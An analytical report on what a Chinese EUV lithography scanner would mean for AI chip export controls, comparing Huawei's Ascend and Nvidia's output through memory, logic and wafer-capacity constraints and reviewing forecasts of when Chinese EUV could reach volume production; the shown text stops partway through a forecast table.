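# What a Chinese EUV Scanner Would Mean for AI Chip Export Controls and Compute Competition

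## What does an EUV scanner do for AI chips?

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints circuit patterns on silicon using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm). The machine that does this is called a scanner, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV scanners. Chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States use them to make the most advanced processors, including those that train and run large AI models. China has none of ASML's EUV scanners, so its chipmakers print their best chips with an older generation of scanner, more slowly and with more waste. In December 2025 Reuters reported, in *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*, that a secret government project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. If the project leads to scanners that factories can use, China will have got around an export ban that the United States and its allies have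 relied on since 2019.

### How a scanner prints a layer

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, and the scanner prints them one at a time. ASML's *Lithography principles* describes the scanner as essentially a projector. Light picks up one layer's pattern from a plate called a mask, and the optics shrink that image and focus it on a wafer, a silicon disc with a light-sensitive coating (the resist). The scanner then moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy beside the last. Other machines etch the printed pattern into the material underneath and deposit fresh material for the next layer. A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to *The Lithography Loophole*, a 2026 report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

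The fineness of the pattern depends on the light. ASML gives the relation, which engineers call the Rayleigh criterion, as

CD = k₁ · λ / NA

where CD is the smallest feature the machine can print, λ is the wavelength, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how much light the optics collect. The factor k₁ depends on the rest of the manufacturing process and cannot fall below 0.25.

The best scanners China can use today are immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines. They use 193 nm light and hold a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35. With k₁ at its minimum, the formula gives a smallest feature of about 36 nm. Standard EUV scanners have a much lower NA, which ASML's *EUV lithography systems* lists as 0.33, but their wavelength is fourteen times shorter, so the formula gives about 10 nm. Factories print somewhat coarser features than either limit. The advantage of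 an EUV scanner is that its limit is roughly three and a half times smaller.

The short wavelength also makes the machine very hard to build. Almost every material, including air and glass, absorbs EUV light, so the whole optical path has to be in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. According to ASML's *Light and lasers*, the machine produces the light by flattening a falling droplet of molten tin with one laser pulse and vaporising it into a glowing plasma with a stronger pulse, 50,000 times a second.

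### Multipatterning

The wires on the densest layers of a 7 nm chip sit about 40 nm apart, centre to centre. A single immersion exposure cannot print lines closer than about 70 nm. Chipmakers get past this limit by multipatterning, building one fine layer out of several coarser passes. In the simplest version, the scanner prints every second line, the fab etches them, and the scanner then prints the lines in between. In another version, the fab coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and strips the line away, leaving two narrow walls in its place. Doing this twice turns one line into four.

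Each extra pass takes scanner time and further rounds of etching and deposition. Each pass also has to line up almost exactly with the last, and a misplaced one can ruin the chip. ASML's current flagship immersion tools have an alignment accuracy, known as overlay, of 2.5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (August 2026). Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the dozen or so most critical layers of a 7 nm chip need two to four exposures each, and that a Chinese fab therefore spends one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, does with EUV. Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, falls as the number of passes rises.

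Chipmakers can produce 7 nm chips without EUV. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018 with immersion DUV, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was selling 7 nm chips by 2022. (Node names are labels for manufacturing generations, and no part of a 7 nm chip need measure 7 nm.) The next generation is harder. SMIC makes a Huawei phone chip, the Kirin 9030, on a 5 nm-class process, but the American Enterprise Institute report cites yields as low as 20 percent. The German technology site Heise, in *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*, calls EUV the only technology so far that can mass-produce complex chips economically from the 5 nm generation on. Without EUV, China can make some 5 nm-class chips, but at a high cost. A scanner that replaced several immersion passes with one exposure would lower that cost and free machine time for more wafers.

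### From scanner to server

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia designs the widely used H100 but owns no factories. TSMC prints the design on wafers in a 5 nm-class process, using ASML's EUV scanners for the finest layers, and cuts each wafer into dies. The H100's logic die, which does the calculating, measures 814 square millimetres, close to the largest area a scanner can print in one exposure. Only about sixty fit on a wafer, so a few badly placed defects ruin a good part of the output. Each die has 80 billion transistors, or about 98 million per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). This measure, called transistor density, is a better guide to a process than its node name.

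High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of memory dies stacked and wired together vertically, sits beside the logic die to supply it with data. During packaging, TSMC mounts the logic die and the HBM stacks on a slab of silicon that connects them. Server makers then install the finished packages, typically eight to a machine.

Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that designs the Ascend line of accelerators, has to fill the same steps with other suppliers.

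| Step | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner for the finest layers | ASML, EUV | ASML, immersion DUV with multipatterning |
| Wafer and logic die | TSMC | SMIC, plus a stock of older TSMC dies |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Foreign stockpiles; Chinese memory makers, CXMT foremost |
| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | Chinese packaging firms |
| Server | Foxconn, Dell, Supermicro and others | Huawei |

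In 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying listed firms without a licence, and in September 2020 Huawei lost access to TSMC. Most of the Ascend accelerators Huawei shipped in 2025 still contained TSMC-made dies, which had reached China before sanctions closed the route. That stock is running out, and production is shifting to SMIC. SMIC has not confirmed that it makes Ascend chips, but *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (The Business Times, October 2026) reports that it is widely believed to. In the same article, Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, says its phone and Ascend chips compete for the same limited capacity.

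An EUV scanner would directly help with only part of AI chip production. EUV matters most for logic, which Fedasiuk and Torres judge the hardest to replicate of three bottlenecks in Chinese accelerator production (logic, memory and packaging). EUV is also relevant to memory. Sander Hofman of ASML wrote in *Making EUV* (2022) that it was taking over the critical layers of memory chips as well as logic. But stacking memory dies into HBM and joining them to a processor require other equipment and skills.

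### Equipment controls and chip controls

The United States and its allies restrict China at two points in the supply chain. Equipment controls cover the machines, parts and servicing a chipmaker needs to produce its own chips, and chip controls cover finished accelerators and high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

The EUV ban is the oldest of the equipment controls discussed here. Washington began pressing the Dutch government in 2018, and the Netherlands has blocked exports of EUV scanners to China since 2019. ASML told Reuters it has never sold one to a customer there. In October 2022 the Biden administration issued much broader rules restricting both advanced accelerators and the American tools for making advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands reached an informal agreement with Washington in January 2023, and later that year the Dutch began to require licences for the more advanced immersion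 DUV scanners. They did not extend the requirement to further models until September 2024, after Chinese firms had stocked up. In December 2024 a US rule tightened control over software that can adapt DUV machines for multipatterning.

Export controls on DUV tools still have gaps. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (Michelle Nie, Autumn Dorsey and Janet Egan, Center for a New American Security, 2025) explains that the rules bar only the most advanced immersion tools from the whole country. The ban on less advanced models covers only named companies, so other Chinese buyers may still order them. ASML also continues to service machines already in China. The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban both sales and servicing of immersion tools to the leading Chinese chipmakers, but it had not become law by August.

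The United States has both tightened and loosened its chip controls. The October 2022 rules cut China off from Nvidia's best accelerators, and in December 2024 the United States added HBM, which hurt Huawei in particular because the leading suppliers are South Korean and American. The Trump administration has since allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory, in return for a quarter of the proceeds. A Chinese EUV scanner would therefore make the 2019 EUV ban largely pointless but leave the other rules in place.

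### The reported prototype

Reuters, citing two people with knowledge of the project, reported that a team of former ASML engineers completed the Shenzhen prototype in early 2025, partly with components from older ASML machines. The prototype generates EUV light but had produced no working chips by December 2025. The government aims to make working chips with it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

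Later reports show no further progress on the machine. Reuters described it in July 2026 as still years from production, and Tom's Hardware wrote in August that it had yet to expose a wafer. In June ASML denied shipping China any EUV system or any part designed specifically for one, after US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly raised the possibility. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, notes that the machines weigh about 180 tonnes and need extensive installation and support, which makes a secret delivery hard to imagine. Huawei's Yu said at a press round table in late September that China was developing EUV equipment and still relied on DUV, but he gave no timetable (Lianhe Zaobao, *华为余承东：中国正研发极紫外光刻设备*).

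The newest hardware comes from a different group, the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex. In October 2026 it showed an EUV light source, which is one component of a scanner, and promised to commercialise it in three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports an output of 15 watts. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, quotes South Korean engineers who see such announcements as partly a bid for funding and partly a message to Washington that its restrictions are futile.

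### Four meanings of "a working scanner"

Press reports and forecasts apply the word "working" to machines at very different stages. At least four achievements can earn it:

1. **Making light.** The source produces 13.5 nm light and the mirrors carry it through the machine.
2. **Exposing a test wafer.** The scanner prints a full-size pattern in resist. A harder version of the same test is to align enough layers to make a chip that functions, even if only a handful do.
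3. **Running on a pilot line.** The machine stands in a chipmaker's plant, where engineers put wafers through it regularly and adjust the masks, the resist and the neighbouring process steps to suit.
4. **Sustaining volume production.** The fab makes saleable wafers on the scanner month after month, at a speed and yield that someone is willing to pay for.

ASML needed more than a decade to get from test machines to volume production. In 2001 it assigned a small team to build a prototype. In 2006 it announced that two demonstration tools had met targets for full-field imaging and overlay and had shipped to research institutes. One of the institutes, in Albany, New York, made the first full-field EUV test chips in 2008. A pre-production machine reached a Samsung research site in 2010. Customers did not release products made with EUV until 2019.

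ASML spent much of the nine years after 2010 making the scanner faster. Its light source was too weak to print wafers at a price customers would accept, and the company struggled to reach 250 watts, which allowed about 125 wafers an hour. If throughput were proportional to power, a 15-watt source like Langdao Silex's would allow fewer than eight wafers an hour. Customers meanwhile had to develop masks, resists and design software for the scanner, which Hofman reports took them one or two further generations of chips.

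The Shenzhen prototype generates EUV light, but no published evidence shows that it has done more. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (2026) compares it to ASML's demonstration tools of 2006 to 2008. That comparison may overstate the prototype's progress, since ASML's tools had already printed full-field images before they left the factory.

Reuters' sources gave 2028 and 2030 as dates for working chips made on the prototype, a milestone that test wafers could meet. CNAS turned this into a claim that the machine would not be commercially viable until 2030 at the earliest, which concerns volume production, a much harder milestone. China's record with older scanners shows how long it can take to get from a prototype to volume production. SMEE, long the country's leading lithography firm, built a prototype 90 nm DUV scanner in 2011, and its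 sales are still negligible, according to the AI Futures Project.

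## How far behind is China's AI chip output without EUV?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million, and its average chip is more than six times as fast, so Huawei's output comes to less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power. An EUV scanner would raise that share only to the extent that a shortage of good logic chips limits Huawei's output. In 2026 the tighter shortage is in HBM, the stacked memory beside the logic die. Epoch AI expects logic to matter much more by 2028, as Chinese memory production grows and Nvidia's chips get faster.

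### Measuring output

Analysts estimate a company's output by multiplying the number of chips it makes by the speed of each. Epoch AI states the result in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is 1,979 trillion operations a second, the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 on 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, reaches about 1,000 trillion and counts as 0.5 H100e. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, does not handle 8-bit numbers natively, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 on 16-bit numbers, which gives about 0.8 H100e.

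H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic speed, but memory bandwidth (the rate at which data reaches the logic die) often limits a chip's performance. When a language model answers a question, the chip first processes the whole prompt, which takes mostly arithmetic. It then produces the answer piece by piece, reading the model's parameters from memory again for each piece. Huawei sells the 950 in two versions, the 950PR for processing prompts and the 950DT, with faster memory, for producing answers and for training. The 950DT has half the H100's arithmetic speed but similar bandwidth, so its H100-equivalent rating understates how well it produces answers.

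Huawei's software is a handicap. Changing only the serving software on one Nvidia system raised its output nearly fivefold, and Epoch AI considers Huawei's programming platform, CANN, years behind Nvidia's CUDA. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, cites DeepSeek researchers' judgement that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100. The chip's specifications imply 80 percent of an H100's performance.

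Networking performance is harder to compare. Training a large model takes tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia connects 72 chips in a rack so that any one can reach any other at full speed. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, with 384 in its current system and 8,192 in one due at the end of 2026. At that size, distant chips share links that can become congested, and Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how well the system handles this. Huawei had planned a successor with 15,488 chips, but the Ascend 960 system it announced in September has 4,096, according to dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026).

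### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI bases its figure of 1.5 million chips on how many Huawei could equip with memory from each available source. The table below gives its unit estimates, and the last column multiplies them by the speed of each chip.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled before the US ban | 430,000 | 340,000 |
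| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Chips with foreign HBM supply more than two-fifths of the total computing power, and chips with Chinese HBM about one-seventh. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis traces most of the foreign memory to Samsung in its report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025). Samsung sent China 11.4 million HBM stacks, 7 million of them in the month between the US announcing its ban in December 2024 and enforcing it. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its smuggling figures are much weaker, because it infers them from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and it calls the result speculative.

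The type of memory in the 950PR, which accounts for half of Huawei's units, is also in doubt. Huawei describes it as HBM of its own design but has not named the manufacturer. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper memory used in phones. The memory's bandwidth is half that of the 910C, and in a purported photograph of the chip the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies for HBM. If Huawei's description is right, China already makes far more HBM than Epoch AI assumes.

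Shipment data provide a partial check on Epoch AI's estimate. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to the market research firm IDC (The Standard, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, 2026). To reach 1.5 million for the year, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, over 60 percent more than in the first. That is possible, since the 950DT goes on sale only in the fourth quarter, but Epoch AI's estimate looks high, if anything. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, has said that the company lacks the capacity to satisfy customers even inside China, so demand is not the obstacle (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*).

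### The memory shortage and CXMT

Once the foreign stockpile is gone, Huawei's output will depend largely on CXMT, China's biggest maker of DRAM, the memory used in HBM stacks. Epoch AI projects that Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028 from Chinese HBM alone, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output that year. The projection uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of the resulting memory in 2026, falling to 65 percent in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It also assumes that XMC, a smaller firm, adds a tenth as much.

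Smuggling HBM would help Huawei but leave it far behind Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers provided in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would make about 11 million H100e, or 11 percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

Epoch AI's deliberately optimistic case for 2030 assumes that China's memory makers process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e, only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The calculation is rough, and it assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, whose specifications Epoch AI had to extrapolate from earlier models. Some analysts expect China to reach 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month by 2030, which would cut the result to between 8 and 13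 million H100e if the other assumptions stayed the same.

News from the autumn of 2026 suggests that CXMT is behind this schedule. It planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, the generation leading suppliers sell most, by the end of the year. But only 20 to 30 percent of its output met specifications, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. In tests, the chips performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. CXMT has also started making HBM3, but only a fifth of that output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) concludes that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume. It found no confirmed production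 at XMC, whose HBM line has been under construction since early 2024.

Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 therefore looks optimistic, at least in its timing. DeepSeek alone wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Prices have risen accordingly, and The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card in September, 20 to 50 percent more than two months before. Epoch AI had assumed $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 offers about 3.4 times as much computing per dollar. At the new price, the B300 offers about six times as much.

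CXMT has the money and factories to catch up. Its three plants can each process about 100,000 DRAM wafers a month, new plants could raise the total past 600,000, and its net profit was 132 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026. It is also building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the Chinese designer Cambricon are testing its HBM3E and could use it in products in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. But ordinary memory is so profitable that CXMT has little commercial reason to divert wafers to HBM, most of which it has to scrap or rework. How fast it converts its lines may depend on pressure from Beijing.

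### The gap in chip performance

In 4-bit arithmetic, an even more compact format, the Ascend 950 reaches 2 petaflops (PFLOPS, or quadrillion operations a second), while Nvidia's B300 reaches 13.5. On paper, the 950 is also slower than the 910C it replaces. Huawei shrank the two logic dies from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400, and Epoch AI thinks the aim was to get more working dies out of SMIC.

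Die size matters so much because it affects yield. Defects land at random, so the chance that a die has none falls exponentially with its area. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, only 12 percent of dies measuring 800 square millimetres would work on the same process. The same formula gives 18 percent for a 910C-sized die and 35 percent for a 950-sized one. McGuire also sees a manufacturing problem behind the step backwards. He suggests that TSMC may have made nearly all the logic dies in Huawei's earlier chips, and SMIC few or none.

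Under its published roadmap, Huawei plans to roughly double computing power with each generation of its Ascend chips, releasing the 960 in 2027, the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. Most of that improvement cannot come from denser transistors. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20 percent denser, so Huawei will have to use larger dies or put more of them in each package. Huawei plans to start stacking logic dies vertically in its Ascend chips in 2030.

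In September 2026, Huawei moved the release of its Ascend 960DT chip up to the first quarter of 2027. If the chip is twice as fast as the Ascend 950, Nvidia's Rubin will be about nine times as fast as Huawei's best chip. McGuire and Epoch AI both forecast a ratio of about 17 for 2027, which is now out of date. Epoch AI's figure matches Rubin's 35 PFLOPS divided by the Ascend 950's 2 PFLOPS, and McGuire expected the Ascend 960 only in the last quarter of 2027. The 960DT will also have 9.6 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, 2.4 times as much as its predecessor, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026).

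*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI's report, accounts for the faster schedule and still puts Huawei about four years behind until 2030. It notes that Huawei now aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations, up from the fourfold gain its earlier plan implied, partly by redesigning its chips for low-precision formats. A gain only in 4-bit arithmetic would not count toward H100-equivalents, which are based on 8-bit speed. An early launch is also weak evidence about volume, since Huawei will still need memory for every chip.

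### From a memory limit to a logic limit

To find out which shortage matters more, Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead over Huawei into two factors. The first is the gap in usable HBM, which depends on the number of memory wafers and how much working HBM they yield. The second is the gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM. Multiplying the two gives the gap in total computing power. The figures assume that Huawei has only Chinese HBM.

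| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total computing power | about 200× | about 100× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

In 2026 memory accounts for most of the gap. By 2028 CXMT should be making far more HBM with better yields, shrinking the memory gap to a seventh of its 2026 size. Over the same two years Nvidia moves to much faster chips, and its lead in computing power per gigabyte more than triples. More memory would then help Huawei less than before, because its logic dies would get less computing out of each gigabyte. Huawei is closer throughout when measured by bandwidth, but Nvidia's lead in bandwidth per gigabyte also grows, from parity to about threefold.

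The ninefold figure depends on the design of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, which is not settled. The chip was first reported to carry about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Because HBM is scarce worldwide, Nvidia is now considering as little as 192 gigabytes, and Epoch AI assumes 256. With the original memory and the highest speed Epoch AI considers possible, Nvidia's lead per gigabyte would be only four- or fivefold. Part of the apparent shift towards logic therefore comes from Nvidia's response to the memory shortage.

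Memory also remains a severe limit in 2028. If Huawei's chips matched Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte that year and Huawei's memory supply stayed the same, its output would rise ninefold, to about 9 million H100e, but would still be only 9 percent of Nvidia's. Better logic, with or without EUV, could not raise Huawei's output much further without more HBM. EUV might also help a little with memory, since CXMT prints its finest DRAM layers by quadruple patterning, but it would not help with stacking the dies.

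### SMIC's wafer capacity

Matching Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory would take far more logic silicon, so the next constraint could be the number of wafers SMIC can process. Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that wafers were not the limit. They put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. At most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. They estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were unlimited, but about 300,000 with Chinese memory alone.

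A rough calculation supports them for 2026. Huawei's 1.07 million Ascend 950s need about 2.1 million logic dies. A wafer holds about 140 such dies, and if 35 percent of them work, SMIC has to process about 3,600 wafers a month, or 6 percent of the capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast. If only 20 percent work, the lowest yield the American Enterprise Institute report cites for SMIC's 5 nm-class process, the share is still about a tenth.

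These shares may understate the strain on SMIC. The forecast covers all of its advanced lines, but the 950 needs SMIC's newest volume process, N+3, which may run on only some of them. Richard Yu has complained that Huawei's phone chips and Ascend chips compete for capacity, which also suggests that SMIC has less to spare than the totals imply. Phone chips are the better business for SMIC because their small dies yield well.

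In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e. If each unit of computing power took as much silicon as it does in the Ascend 950, and yields stayed at 35 percent, SMIC would have to process roughly 80,000 to 120,000 wafers a month for Ascend chips alone. That is at least as much as all the advanced capacity forecast for 2027. Better yields and designs would lower the figure, perhaps by half, and SMIC will keep building plants. Even so, a large supply of Chinese HBM would make logic wafers a major constraint instead of a minor one. A Chinese EUV scanner would be most valuable in this situation, because denser transistors would put more computing power on each wafer.

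### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of Huawei's output range widely, even for years that have already passed.

| Estimate | Published | Huawei chips, 2025 | Huawei chips, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 on Chinese HBM alone |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million |
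| Epoch AI | September 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department put Huawei's output for the year at only 200,000 AI chips. IDC counted more than that in the first half alone. McGuire took his median case from the top of the range of public projections and doubled it to get a high case, which he considered very aggressive. Later estimates for 2025 are closer to his high case than to his median case.

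Patel and colleagues were right about the HBM shortage but overestimated how much it would limit chip output. They doubted that Huawei could make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei put what appears to be slower memory into half of its chips and designed them for the task that slower memory hurts least. Epoch AI estimates that it also had enough foreign HBM left for half a million more chips. The forecast for Chinese HBM has held up better. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips is close to the lower end of the earlier range, but it implies a smaller supply of memory because it counts 950DTs, which need four HBM stacks each, rather than 910Cs, which need eight.

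The estimates differ less on Huawei's computing power relative to Nvidia's than on chip counts. In McGuire's high case, Huawei makes 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Epoch AI also estimates just under 4 percent for 2026, but counts about 500,000 fewer Huawei chips and 850,000 fewer Nvidia chips. The agreement is partly luck, but both find a gap so large that an error of a factor of two in Huawei's output would make little difference. Whether Huawei's output will grow after 2026 is less certain. McGuire assumes that its chip count doubles in 2027, while Epoch AI's projection from Chinese HBM implies a fall once the foreign stockpile is gone.

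### Beyond Nvidia and Huawei

Nvidia and Huawei are each only part of their country's industry. Google and Amazon also design accelerators, and they draw on the same world supply of HBM as Nvidia. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes 52 percent of that supply in 2026 and 44 percent in both 2027 and 2028. If every other buyer got as much computing power per gigabyte of HBM as Nvidia does, total output outside China would be about 44 million H100e in 2026, nearly twice Nvidia's 23 million. If they got half as much, it would be about 34 million.

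China's total AI chip output is larger than Huawei's. IDC gives Huawei 28 percent of the accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, T-Head 7 percent, Cambricon 5 percent, Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin 4 percent and Hygon 3 percent. Huawei therefore shipped about 60 percent of these five companies' units. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese computing power higher, at about 80 percent. Depending on which figure is closer, Chinese companies together make 1.1 to 1.5 million H100e in 2026.

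With both corrections, output outside China is 23 to 40 times China's in 2026, compared with 26 times for Nvidia and Huawei alone, so the omissions roughly cancel out. For 2028, if Chinese companies have only Chinese HBM, the same method gives a gap of 100 to 150 times, slightly larger than the hundredfold gap between Nvidia and Huawei.

Some of the chips in the Chinese total also come from factories abroad. After a US rule of 16 November 2026 tightened checks on foreign chipmakers, TSMC and Samsung began to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. These chips depend on foreign EUV scanners, and Chinese fabs would have to replace the lost chips if the pause became permanent. Chinese developers now also rely heavily on imported, smuggled and rented Nvidia chips, so they can use considerably more computing power than Chinese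 companies produce.

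## When could Chinese EUV scanners make chips in volume?

Chinese fabs will probably not make chips in volume on Chinese EUV scanners until the second half of the 2030s. Even if China developed the machine twice as fast as ASML did, volume production would start only in the early or middle 2030s. The 2028 and 2030 dates in press reports are for a working chip from the Shenzhen prototype, which a laboratory can make years before a factory has chips to sell.

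### What each published date refers to

A few working chips from a test wafer would be enough to meet either of the dates that Reuters' sources gave. Some later articles replace the government's 2028 target with a much harder one. For example, The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade*, an April 2026 reprint from the Korea Herald, describes China's goal as mass production by 2028.

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that by 2030 China would have fully domestic DUV scanners and "pre-commercial" EUV scanners. The AI Futures Project objects that ASML had "pre-commercial" EUV machines from 2006 to 2019, the period from the first demonstration tools to the first products on sale. Patel's prediction could therefore be right whether volume production starts in 2031 or in the 2040s.

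News outlets have reported a September 2026 forecast by analysts at the bank UBS in two ways. The headline of TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* implies only that China will not match the tool before 2030, but the article's summary has "within a decade". TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) and Lianhe Zaobao's *瑞银：中国未来十年料难赶上ASML顶尖光刻技术* both give the period as the next ten years, which would mean no viable Chinese alternative until about 2036. The longer period also fits the analysts' reasoning, which puts China roughly where ASML stood in 2004, 15 years before its EUV machines went into mass production.

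The comparison with 2004 is rough because the UBS analysts based it on patents, particularly on light sources and laser subsystems. Patents show how much research is under way on those parts, but not whether a secret project has made the parts work together, and patents on lasers reveal little about mirrors.

Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, says a one-off demonstration is possible but thinks China is unlikely to develop a system for high-volume manufacturing within the next decade. The Star's article reports this ten-year forecast, but its headline shortens it to "this decade".

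ASML and its suppliers usually give a lag rather than a date. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, spoke in 2024 of 10 to 15 years. *EUV-Lithografie-Technologie* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a senior manager at Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML's scanners, put the lag at about 15 years. The dates implied by a lag of 10 to 15 years depend on the starting point. If China reaches volume production 10 to 15 years after ASML's customers did in 2019, it would begin between 2029 and 2034. If it needs 10 to 15 years from 2024, it would begin between 2034 and 2039. TrendForce (2025) instead reports Fouquet's remark as an estimate of how far the EUV ban would set back China's whole chip industry.

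Public forecasting questions have a similar problem. The forecasting site Metaculus asks, "When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?" The answer depends on when a "fully functional EUV lithography machine" exists, and the AI Futures Project notes that a single prototype might qualify many years before China has high-volume machines. In 2021, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, asked seven experts when China would have an internationally competitive photolithography industry, which would require much more than one machine.

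| Forecast | Date | What the date is for |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government's target, reported by Reuters | 2028 | Working chips from the prototype |
| People close to the project, reported by Reuters | 2030 | Working chips from the prototype |
| Patel | 2030 | EUV scanners at some stage before commercial use |
| UBS | After about 2036 | A viable alternative to ASML's EUV scanners |
| Ahn | After about 2036 | A scanner fit for high-volume manufacturing |
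| AI Futures Project | 2037–2044 | Large-scale commercial production at 5 nm |

All three forecasts of volume production fall after 2035. Forecasters who give 2030 or earlier have an easier milestone in mind.

### Forecasting from ASML's history

The AI Futures Project published its forecast with the online publication The Substrate in June 2026. The forecast begins with a base rate, an estimate based on how long the same task took before. For EUV, that estimate comes from a single case, ASML's.

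The forecast estimates when China could reach large-scale commercial production at 5 nm with Chinese EUV scanners and at 7 nm with Chinese immersion DUV scanners. It uses two methods for each. The industry method starts from the year China began and adds the number of years the world's chip industry needed to reach the same milestone. The product method matches China's best current machine to an old ASML machine and adds the number of years ASML needed from that point.

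| Milestone and method | Years needed outside China | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, industry | 1997 to 2020: 23 | 2015, industrial plan sets EUV as a goal | 2038 |
| EUV, industry | 1997 to 2020: 23 | 2021, Huawei takes a central role | 2044 |
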